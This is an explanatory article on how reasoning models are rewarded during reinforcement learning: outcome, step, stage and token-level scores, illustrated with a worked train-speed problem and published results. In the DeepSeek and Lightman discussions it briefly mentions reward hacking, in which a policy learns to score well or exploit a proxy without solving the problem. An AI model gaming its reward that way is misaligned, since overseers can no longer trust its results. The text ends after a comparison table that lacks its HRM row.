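# Preference trees and step-level scores versus token-level rewards for training reasoning models

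## Rewards for whole answers, steps and tokens

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. The procedure may give one score to the whole answer or a separate score to each step of the reasoning. It may also only mark which of two continuations is better. The most detailed grading gives a separate reward to every token, the unit of text that a model writes at a time, which is about a short word or part of one. Researchers disagree about which level of detail is worth the effort it requires.

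### How a score changes the model

A language model writes a solution one token at a time. Given the problem and the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws the next one. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this process in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the problem plus the partial solution, or prefix. The action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The policy, the rule that gives probabilities for the next action, is the language model. Episodes can be long. According to Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a solution to a grade-school word problem takes about 500 tokens, while the model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from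 the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

The most common set-up uses an outcome reward, which comes only at the end of the model's answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where a program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer and assigns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Step-level rewards grade each step, a stretch of reasoning that a grader treats as one unit, often a line or a sentence or two. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) represents them as a reward on the last token of each step and zero everywhere else. A token-level reward puts a number on every token.

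Whatever the grain, the update itself acts on tokens. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers write the updates of several training methods in one common form, which in simplified notation is

update ∝ Σₜ wₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t, π is the policy, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would make that token more probable after that prefix. All the feedback enters through the multiplier wₜ, which makes the token more likely in that position if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. Disputes about rewards are therefore about what value wₜ should have for each token.

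### Value, advantage and credit

The raw score is a poor multiplier because the model gets a 1 on an easy problem almost regardless of what it writes. A better multiplier compares the result with what the policy would have achieved anyway. This comparison requires the value of a prefix, which is the probability that a given policy reaches a right answer when it continues from that partial solution. The value depends on both the prefix and the policy, so a half-finished proof may have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.1 for a weak one.

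The advantage of a token or step is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average from the same point. With no reward before the end, the advantage equals the value after the token or step minus the value before it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of a partial solution by feeding it back to the model, sampling several rollouts (continuations that run to the end of the answer), and taking the fraction that are correct.

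Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an answer caused its success or failure. The problem is older than language models. In 1961, Marvin Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" (quoted in Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*).

### A wrong solution in three steps

Suppose a model is asked for the speed, in kilometres per hour, of a train that covers 60 kilometres in 45 minutes. The right answer is 80. The model's first step (12 tokens) correctly converts 45 minutes to 0.75 hours. Its second step (15 tokens) multiplies 60 by 0.75 instead of dividing, and gets 45. Its third step (9 tokens) gives 45 kilometres per hour as the final answer.

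The values below are invented for illustration. The policy solves this problem half the time, so the value at the start is 0.5. After the conversion, it succeeds three times in four, so the value rises to 0.75. After the wrong multiplication, the value falls to 0.125. One continuation in eight still reaches the right answer, perhaps because the model checks the result and notices that a train covering 60 kilometres in under an hour must be going faster than 45 kilometres per hour. After step 3, the wrong answer is final and the value is 0.

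| Step | Tokens | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Convert minutes to hours | 12 | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 2. Multiply instead of divide | 15 | 0.75 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| 3. Give the final answer | 9 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |

The three advantages add up to −0.5, which is the outcome minus the starting value, 0 − 0.5. If V₀ is the starting value and V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the values after each step, the sum is (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂). V₁ and V₂ cancel, leaving V₃ − V₀ whatever the values are. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity for individual tokens in *OPPO*. The 36 token advantages of this solution must therefore also add up to −0.5, and the 15 inside step 2 to −0.625. Because the outcome and the starting value fix the total, credit assignment affects only how that total is divided among the steps or tokens.

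The identity holds for exact values under a single policy, but it may not hold for other step scores, such as a grader's marks for right and wrong. Such marks can also mean something different from advantages. Step 3 makes no new mistake, since it accurately reports the result of step 2, but its advantage is negative because it removes the remaining chance of a correction.

### GRPO, PPO and DPO

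In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that recurs throughout this field. GRPO samples several answers to one problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Under an outcome reward, every token in an answer gets this result as its advantage.

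Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually trains a second network to estimate the value of every prefix, and uses those estimates to compute an advantage for each token. Its other main feature is a clipping rule, described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old probability.

Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains a model on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. It needs no separate reward model, because the scaled log ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under a reference model serves as an implicit reward. Each update raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, most strongly when the model currently ranks the pair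 wrongly.

Of the three methods, only PPO in its usual form gives different tokens of one answer different multipliers, and these are not necessarily accurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's value networks barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps in mathematical reasoning, which may be why the simpler methods perform about as well as PPO.

### Four ways to label the train problem

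The easiest label to produce is a single verdict that the whole answer is wrong. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers and four are right. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each right answer gets +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. The train solution is wrong, so all 36 of its tokens receive −1, which lowers the probability of the correct conversion in step 1 as well as the faulty multiplication in step 2.

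But other answers in the sample will open with the same conversion and succeed. Since three in four do, the average multiplier on those 12 tokens over many answers is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = +0.5. The outcome reward for step 1 is therefore noisy but has the right sign on average, and the noise means that training needs more samples. Outcome rewards can also produce large gains. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, with 16 sampled answers per question, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Zhang judges that one shared advantage works reasonably for single answers of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, where few decisions matter, and much less well for agents that act over dozens of turns.

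When every answer in a group fails, all rewards equal their mean, so every advantage is zero. Fan and colleagues often saw this while training a small model on agent tasks. In the first round, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 task groups on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

Failed answers often contain correct steps worth keeping. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong answers from training and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, this correct opening made up 34% of the steps, close to the one in three in the train solution. They then cut off the model's wrong answers to 2025 AIME problems before the first error and sampled 32 continuations from each opening. On 8 of the 30 problems, the model had failed all 32 original attempts but reached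 a right answer from at least one opening. The openings probably helped, but some of these successes may be due only to the extra attempts, since the model had 32 tries from each of up to 32 openings.

Scoring each of the three steps would separate the good opening from the error. The scores could be marks (right for step 1, wrong for step 2 and open to debate for step 3), the values 0.75, 0.125 and 0, or the advantages in the table. They can come from people, as in the PRM800K dataset, or from a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. Any of these scores would locate the error in step 2 but not identify the multiplication among that step's 15 tokens, so another rule has to assign the score to tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues give every token in a step the same advantage, here −0.625. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a narrower rule that assigns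 a segment's advantage only to a few critical tokens in it.

Another method is to keep step 1, sample a second attempt at step 2 that divides 60 by 0.75 and gets 80, and mark it as better than the original. Datasets such as UltraInteract arrange these comparisons in preference trees. Both branches share step 1, so the comparison doesn't penalize it, and it includes the right operation alongside the wrong one. The label doesn't record how much worse the original step is. It would be the same if the faulty step had lowered the value from 0.75 to 0.7 instead of to 0.125.

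With 36 token rewards, most of the −0.625 could in principle fall on the one or two tokens where the model commits to multiplying, and almost none on the tokens that complete the arithmetic. Li and colleagues argue more generally that if only a few tokens decide the outcome, a uniform advantage dilutes the signal on those tokens and adds noise on the others.

### The price of a finer label

Finer labels locate the error more precisely, but each label is harder to obtain and check. With eight rollouts per point, estimating the values at the two boundaries inside the train solution takes 16 extra continuations, while estimating them after every token but the last takes 280. An answer of 23,000 tokens would need about 184,000 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long. Eight rollouts per point also give noisy estimates. The standard error on the estimated advantage of step 1 would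 be about 0.23, nearly as large as the advantage itself (+0.25), although the drop at step 2 would be clear. Differences between neighbouring tokens are usually even smaller.

Steps are harder to check than whole answers, and tokens are harder still. A program can compare a final answer with a reference, but this doesn't work for every problem. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is difficult to determine. Steps need a judge. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek dropped process reward models early in R1's development because fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning, the correctness of intermediate steps is hard to judge, and using a model to assign rewards can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to score well without solving the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* notes a further difficulty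 with long answers, which is that the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote first.

Liu and colleagues accept much of this but still defend a narrower kind of step label. They argue that steps rarely have well-defined true numerical scores, but that the position of the first wrong step is usually well defined and people can check it. In the train problem, two graders would probably agree that step 2 is the first wrong step, but they would have no comparable way to decide whether its ninth token deserves −0.4 or −0.1.

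## The case for scoring every reasoning step

If graders can usually agree on which step of a solution first goes wrong, it makes sense to train models on that information. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) argues that step labels make credit assignment easier, a point much later work repeats. A reward model trained only on final answers has to infer where each failed solution went wrong. This is hardest on difficult problems, where most attempts contain an error somewhere and the model learns little from one more failure. Step labels identify the first error and show that the steps before it were good.

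Supporters also argue that step labels give people more control over what a model learns. A person can read a step, see its label and disagree with it, while the preferences behind outcome rewards are harder to inspect. Step labels also reward reasoning that people endorse. An outcome reward treats every route to the right answer equally, so a model that wrote 80 kilometres per hour in the train problem because trains often travel at that speed would get the same reward as one that divided correctly. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI consider step supervision inherently safer for this reason, since a right answer is only a proxy for good reasoning and a model may learn to exploit it.

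*VeriGate* (2026) notes that a trustworthy program that checks final answers is hard to fool, whereas a process reward model (PRM) is itself a trained model and can be biased, badly calibrated or open to exploitation. The case for step scores therefore depends on a supply of accurate labels and on evidence that a PRM trained on them does better than an answer check.

### Human labels in PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues had people grade solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions with each step on its own line, and the graders marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also moves the solution forward. Everything else is negative. The graders knew the right final answer but saw no reference solution,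 because seeing one might have biased them towards one route. After filtering, the dataset, PRM800K, held about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

In about 95% of the dataset, graders stopped at the first negative step. In the train solution, they would have marked step 1 positive and step 2 negative, and left step 3 ungraded. This rule kept the work close to that of judging whole solutions, because a grader who can't rely on an easily checked answer has to look for the first mistake anyway. It also simplified the comparison with outcome labels, since both kinds of label show whether a solution contains an error, and step labels add only the position of the first one.

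To avoid wasting the graders' time on obvious errors, the researchers looked for convincing wrong answers, solutions that their best PRM so far rated highly although the final answer was wrong. The PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. They collected most of the data in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. Because they selected for wrong answers, only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a right answer, although 73% of the graded steps are correct.

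Lightman and colleagues estimate that this selection made each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. They based the estimate on a simulation that used a large PRM in place of human graders, since repeating the human labelling would have cost too much. In the same simulation, retraining the model that selected the solutions was unstable and brought no improvement.

The PRM they trained on PRM800K estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. If it gave the three steps of the train solution 0.95, 0.1 and 0.6, the solution would score 0.057. The researchers tested it by best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions and the reward model picks one. With 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, the PRM's choice was right 78.2% of the time. It beat majority voting, which takes the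 most common final answer, and an outcome reward model, which learns to predict whether a whole solution is right, and its lead grew with N. On 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

Those results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger, while the PRM's consisted mostly of convincing but wrong solutions. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they trained every reward model on the same solutions. One series of models used step labels from the large PRM, up to the first error. Another used a single label per solution, which was positive only if the same PRM accepted every step. The last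 used a single label based on a check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

The best evidence here for the credit-assignment argument is the comparison between the large PRM's two kinds of label, which differ only in whether they give the position of the error. The comparison with answer checks is less controlled, because the large PRM had learned from human labels and could reject a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found similar accuracy from step and outcome labels on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study's much smaller number of step labels.

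All of these experiments tested how well reward models score finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the model that wrote the solutions with reinforcement learning, so they did not test their claim that step rewards would make a model reason in ways people endorse.

### Labels from rollouts

Human grading on this scale is slow and expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, replaced the graders with rollouts. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To label step i, a language model that they call the completer writes N continuations from the end of that step, and a program compares the final answers a₁ … a_N with the known answer a*. This gives two possible labels:

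hard label: yᵢ = 1 if aⱼ = a* for at least one j, and 0 otherwise

soft label: yᵢ = (number of continuations with aⱼ = a*) / N

The soft label estimates the value of the prefix under the completer. The hard label records only whether the completer ever succeeded. With N = 8, Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 270,000 to problems from MATH.

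Suppose the completer makes eight attempts from the end of each step of the train solution, and 6, 1 and 0 of them succeed. The soft labels are 0.75, 0.125 and 0, and the hard labels are 1, 1 and 0. The hard label marks the faulty multiplication in step 2 as correct because one continuation corrected the mistake. A PRM that learned from the hard labels would place the first error at step 3, one step too late.

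More rollouts make this problem worse. If each continuation from step 2 has a one-in-eight chance of recovering, the probability that the step gets a passing hard label is 41% with four rollouts, 66% with eight and 88% with sixteen. Wang, Li and colleagues compared hard labels with their own judgement of 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. With four rollouts from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the labels matched their judgement on 86% of the steps, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way because the sample was small. Agreement fell with more rollouts, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to human judgement as rollouts increased, but PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well. The researchers used hard labels because they were simpler to train on.

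Rollouts can also label a correct step as wrong. On a problem so hard that the completer succeeds from a correct prefix only 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66% of cases and the correct step gets a 0. A rollout label therefore depends partly on the completer's ability. Larger completers produced better labels in this study, and a completer whose training data left out the test questions produced much worse ones.

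Wang, Li and colleagues also used their PRM to train models, using PPO with a reward at the end of every step. Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model, scored 28.6% on MATH before this training, 31.3% after PPO with an outcome reward model and 33.0% after PPO with step rewards. Step rewards therefore added 1.7 points to the 2.7 gained with outcome rewards. On GSM8K, the scores were 77.9%, 81.8% and 84.1%, in the same order. The results for LLaMA2-7B ranked the same way on both tests, with smaller differences on MATH. Because the outcome rewards came from a learned model, the experiment doesn't show that step rewards beat the direct answer checks that DeepSeek later used for R1.

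### Correctness, chance of success and progress

Researchers use the term "step score" both for the correctness labels that PRM800K's graders assign and for the chance of success that Math-Shepherd estimates with rollouts. A step is correct or incorrect given the problem and the steps before it, but the chance of success also depends on which model continues from that point. A third measure, progress, is the change in that chance due to the step, also called the step's advantage. In the train solution, which has a starting value of 0.5, the three measures differ.

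| Step | Correct? | Hard label | Chance of success (soft label) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Convert minutes to hours | Yes | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 2. Multiply instead of divide | No | 1 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| 3. Give the final answer | Follows from step 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |

A reasoning step can be correct without being useful. Restating the problem makes no progress, and a valid algebraic step may lead a weak model into a calculation it can't finish. PRM800K's labels combine correctness and usefulness, since its graders marked a step positive only if it was both.

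In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step reward should measure progress, meaning how much the step changes the chance of success. They don't reward correctness, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps before it discovers the answer. They also object to rewarding the chance of success itself, because that gives a step credit for the position it started from. Their example uses beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only those with the highest scores. The search keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and discards one that raised it by 0.20, because the first step began from a more promising position.

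The choice of model for measuring progress turns out to matter. Progress under the policy in training adds nothing on average, because the outcome reward already pushes each step in proportion to its advantage. That is where the average multiplier of +0.5 on step 1 came from in the GRPO example: it is the advantage of +0.25 divided by the standard deviation of 0.5. Adding the same advantage again as a step reward makes the push larger without changing its direction. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a different model, the prover, and give each step the effective reward

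Q(policy) + α · A(prover)

where Q is the policy's chance of success after the step, A is the change in the prover's chance of success, and α sets the weight of the second term.

The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak one fails from every prefix and a very strong one succeeds from every prefix, so in both cases nearly all steps get a progress score close to zero. A convenient family of provers samples K continuations from the policy and keeps a right one if there is any. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Applied to the train solution, the formula gives these progress scores:

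| Prover | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy itself (K = 1) | +0.25 | −0.625 | −0.125 |
| Best of 4 | +0.06 | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Best of 32 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.99 |

With 32 tries, the prover almost always recovers from the wrong multiplication, so the penalty falls on the final answer instead. On harder problems, a moderate K instead strengthens the signal. A step that raises the policy's chance of success from 0.02 to 0.05 scores 0.03 under the policy itself but about 0.11 under best of 4.

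Setlur and colleagues tested this on MATH using Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They trained verifiers to predict the prover's progress and used them to guide beam search. Best-of-4 sampling worked better as a prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32, and the 27-billion-parameter model gained more from the 9-billion-parameter prover than from one of its own size. The search was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome reward model.

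In reinforcement learning, the progress rewards were 5 to 6 times more sample-efficient than outcome rewards from a learned model, and gave more than 6% higher accuracy. The researchers say earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved on outcome models by only 1–2%, a range that includes Math-Shepherd's 1.7-point gain. For both models they trained this way, the best prover was the 2-billion-parameter one. The policies became stronger than this prover within a few updates, so they were probably not just imitating a better model. The researchers attribute the gain to exploration, since the policy kept trying useful steps that had earned a positive reward in failed attempts.

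Progress can also serve as a label for training a judge. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that a hard rollout label treats a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. They compared this absolute label with two relative ones. The first marks a step as good if Setlur and colleagues' effective reward is above zero. The second marks it as good if the chance of success after the step, divided by the chance before it, exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. In the train solution these ratios are 1.5, 0.17 and 0, so the second label passes step 1 and fails step 2, as a human grader would.

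The STEPWISER judge writes an analysis of each step before giving a verdict, whereas a conventional PRM is a classifier that outputs a score. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge when its verdict matches the label. Xiong and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on ProcessBench, which requires a judge to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or to recognize that there is none. Human experts labeled the solutions. A judge's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them.

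| Judge | Absolute label | Relative label (effective reward) | Relative label (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B parameters, classifier | 27.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |
| 1.5B parameters, written analysis | 36.1 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| 7B parameters, classifier | 38.9 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| 7B parameters, written analysis | 53.8 | 61.9 | 60.5 |

Relative labels brought a large gain only for the 7-billion-parameter judge that wrote an analysis. In the other three rows, they made little difference or did worse, and the form of the judge mattered more than the label. ProcessBench tests correctness, yet training the 7-billion-parameter judge on changes in the chance of success made it better at finding the errors that people had marked, probably because a first mistake usually causes a sharp drop in that chance.

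These labels take a lot of computation to produce. Xiong and colleagues drew 16 rollouts at each step of solutions to 40,000 problems, which took about 14 days on eight A100 processors for the 7-billion-parameter model. It would have taken longer if they had split solutions at blank lines, as is common. Instead, they first taught the model to divide its reasoning into self-contained chunks, which reduced the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 without changing the model's accuracy.

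### Labels from judges, provers and planners

Rollouts require a known final answer and a lot of computing, so researchers have looked for other sources of step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of datasets, many of which combine automatic labels with a smaller number of human ones. OmegaPRM uses fewer rollouts because it finds the first error with a divide-and-conquer search instead of testing every step.

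Instead of using rollouts, researchers often have a strong language model grade the steps. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, trained a PRM for reasoning about images on 100,000 examples with rollout labels and another 100,000 that GPT-4o had graded as good, neutral or bad. They counted a neutral step as correct only if the final answer was right, so their step labels partly repeat the outcome label. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) extends the approach to agents that analyse data. One language model makes a first pass over the steps, and a second assigns one of three reward levels. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses no known answers and combines many attempts by a model to verify the same solution. All of these labels depend on the grader's ability to reason.

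Problems in a formal language avoid that dependence, because a program can check whether each step is right. Zheng and colleagues describe FOVER, a dataset that takes its step labels from formal verification tools such as the proof checker Isabelle. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) use planning problems, each with a starting state, a set of permitted actions and a goal. Typical examples are restacking blocks, delivering packages and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. Each action counts as one reasoning step. A planning program that always finds the shortest solution sorts the possible actions into five classes, and a template turns each action into an English sentence.

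| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules of the problem | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable, such as pushing a box into a corner | 0.25 |
| Has to be undone later | 0.5 |
| Is valid but lies on no shortest solution | 0.75 |
| Lies on a shortest solution | 1 |

The resulting dataset, PDDL2PRM, contains 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains. An action's class does not depend on sampling noise or disagreement between graders. However, the scores assigned to the classes are a convention, and they combine correctness, which the lowest class concerns, with progress towards the goal, which the upper three concern. An action that makes the goal unreachable scores 0.25, even though no policy could succeed after it.

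Pisano and Navigli added these steps to existing training sets and measured the effect on PRMs built from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Adding them to Math-Shepherd raised the ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.0, and adding them to PRM800K raised it from 60.6 to 62.9. A PRM that was already strong barely improved, from 73.5 to 73.6. On questions from biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic, the same three PRMs rose from 4.6 to 18.4, from 27.6 to 33.5 and from 28.2 to 31.8. The new labels helped most where the existing ones were weakest, but outside mathematics they helped even the strong PRM. They can only supplement other data, because the template sentences lack the fluency of ordinary written reasoning.

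*RelPRM* (2026) applies the same principle to images. A program generates a scene and a question about spatial relations, comparisons, orderings or connections, and running the program gives the correct intermediate results. The labels for an erroneous solution are recomputed at each step, so a step after a mistake isn't automatically wrong. A similar rule could mark step 3 of the train solution as correct, whereas PRM800K would leave it unlabelled and a hard rollout label would mark it as wrong.

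### Rubrics tied to steps

Exact labels exist only for problems that a program can represent. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to ordinary mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and had a language model judge every step. In solutions with a right answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, and half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with a wrong answer, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were correct. Because an outcome reward treats all steps in a solution alike, it reinforces the wrong steps in the first group and penalizes the correct steps in the second.

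The second figure, 49.9%, includes some reasoning that a model should not repeat. The judge was told to assume that the earlier steps were right, so a step that faithfully carried an error forward, like step 3 of the train solution, could count as correct. This probably explains why the share is higher than the 34% that Liu and colleagues found when they counted only the steps before the first error.

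To reward steps separately, Xie and colleagues wrote a rubric for each of about 16,000 problems. They had GPT-5 solve each problem several times, sorted the solutions by whether the answer was right, and asked the model to list what distinguished the two groups. Each rubric item describes a step that a good solution needs, a known mistake, or an especially good idea. For one algebra problem, the rubric has an item for multiplying the two given equations and another for the mistake of dropping a term when expanding the product. During training, a smaller language model identifies which items apply to an answer and which step each belongs to.

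A rubric for the train problem might contain two needed steps, converting the minutes and dividing distance by time, and one mistake, multiplying them. Xie and colleagues divide a total of 0.8 among the needed steps and −1 among the mistakes, so step 1 would get 0.4 and step 2 would get −1. The method then compares each score with the scores for the same step number in other attempts at the problem. If every attempt converts the minutes correctly in its first step, that step's reward becomes zero because it doesn't distinguish one attempt from another. The method adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage from the final answer. The comparison assumes that the second step of one attempt corresponds to the second step of another, which becomes less likely as solutions grow longer and more varied.

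The most informative baseline in this study uses the same rubrics and judge but combines all rubric items into one score for the whole answer. Compared with this baseline, tying the items to steps raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 68.96% to 72.53% for Qwen3-8B and from 73.06% to 75.81% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Since the rubrics were identical, the difference must come from how the training method used them. Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from two benchmarks with only one sampled answer per problem, so the size of that gain is uncertain. On the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues used, the smaller model reached 94.4% with a single attempt, compared with 78.2% for the best of 1,860 attempts in 2023.

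Xie and colleagues also tested whether step rewards improve the reasoning as well as the answers, a question Lightman and colleagues had left open. On the 2025 AIME, the model with step-wise rubrics gave a right answer with no wrong steps on 14 of 30 problems, compared with 10 of 29 for the model with a single rubric score. None of its right answers contained a step that the judge marked wrong, while two of the other model's did. Endless self-correction appeared in 26.5% of its answers, compared with 48.1% of the other model's. The counts of sound solutions are small and depend on a language model's verdicts, but the difference is in the direction that advocates of step scores predicted.

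By the standards of the original argument, the rubric items have another advantage: a person can read the reason for each reward. However, the judge that applies them makes errors. On 664 items, it agreed with two of the researchers 89.3% of the time about whether an item applied and 80.7% of the time about which step it belonged to.

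## The case for scoring larger units such as stages and segments

A step score depends on where the step begins and ends, and a line of text isn't always a useful unit. A line may only finish some arithmetic that was unlikely to go wrong, or it may contain a mistake that the next line corrects. Some researchers therefore score larger units. A stage is one or more steps with a single function, such as planning or checking. A segment, in the broadest sense, is any continuous run of tokens, although Zhang uses the term only for a span with a meaning of its own.

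Larger units need fewer value estimates, so each estimate can use more continuations. In the train solution, the 280 continuations for the token-by-token estimate could instead be split between the two step boundaries. Each boundary would then get 140 continuations instead of eight, which would reduce the standard error of the value after step 1 from 0.15 to 0.04. Value also tends to change more over a long stretch, which makes the changes easier to distinguish from noise. A unit of several steps can also contain both a mistake and its repair. If step 3 had rejected 45 kilometres per hour as too slow and divided instead, a joint score for steps 2 and 3 could reflect the recovery.

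### Plans, execution and the stages of medical reasoning

*Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) splits each step into a plan, which states a sub-question or subgoal, and an execution, which carries it out. In step 2 of the train solution, the plan is to multiply distance by time and the execution is 60 × 0.75 = 45. The arithmetic is right but the plan is wrong. A search that scores the two together discards good plans because of arithmetic errors and uses samples to carry out bad ones.

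The method, called DREAM, first samples several plans and keeps those that a reward model ranks highest. It then samples and scores several executions of each remaining plan. Suppose 30% of plans are correct, and 30% of executions of a correct plan are correct. With perfect scoring, a search over whole steps would need about 11 attempts on average to get both right, while a two-phase search would need about 3.3 plans and 3.3 executions.

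DREAM gives each plan and each execution a hard label based on five rollouts from that point. Each rollout from a plan executes it afresh, so one unlucky execution can't by itself give the plan a bad label. With the same reward model and written format, two-phase search generally beat beam search over whole steps on GSM8K and MATH. These experiments used the scores only to guide a fixed model's search, so they don't show whether scoring plans and executions separately helps in training.

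In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained on stage scores. They took their stages from evidence-based medicine, which asks doctors to frame a clear clinical question (ask), find relevant evidence (acquire), judge its relevance and support (appraise), connect it to the patient (apply), and review the reasoning and decision (assess). They worked with clinicians on 26 yes-or-no criteria and tried them on 300 sample solutions. They then merged strongly correlated criteria, dropped those that nearly every solution met or failed, and rewrote those that seldom applied, which left 15.

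FaithMed's models answer a medical question over several turns, each ending in a search or an answer. A judge model grades each turn only on the relevant stages, and a turn can fall under several at once. The judge grades the first turn on the "ask" criteria, a search on "acquire", a turn that follows retrieved evidence on "appraise" and "apply", and the answer on "assess". The method then compares each turn's score with those of turns in similar situations and adds the result to the GRPO advantage with a weight of 0.05.

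Adding stage rewards to outcome rewards raised average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks from 41.0% to 47.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 56.5% to 61.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model. When the researchers first fine-tuned the models on successful solutions from DeepSeek-R1, stage rewards added only 1.1 and 2.1 points.

The stages also depended on one another. When the researchers removed the "ask" criteria from the smaller model's reward, its score for asking fell by 3.2 points, but its scores for appraising and assessing fell more, by 4.4 and 4.8. A badly framed question probably makes the later stages harder.

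### Judging two steps together

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, address mistakes that a later step repairs. They train their hierarchical reward model (HRM) on single steps and on merged pairs of consecutive steps. A merged pair is labeled positive if its second step is positive, and negative otherwise. A mistake followed by a good correction therefore becomes a positive example. Two consecutive neutral steps become a negative one, because the researchers want to discourage reasoning that makes no progress. They merge only two steps because longer groups mix labels in ways that no simple rule can resolve. In use, the HRM scores one step at a time, like an ordinary PRM.

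The researchers trained small reward models on human labels from PRM800K, then used them to help a 72-billion-parameter model solve problems. The PRM and the HRM each chose among N candidates at each step, while an outcome reward model chose among N finished solutions.

| Reward model | N = 2 | N = 8 | N = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 62.2% | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| PRM | 70.0% | 61.1% | 57.7% |
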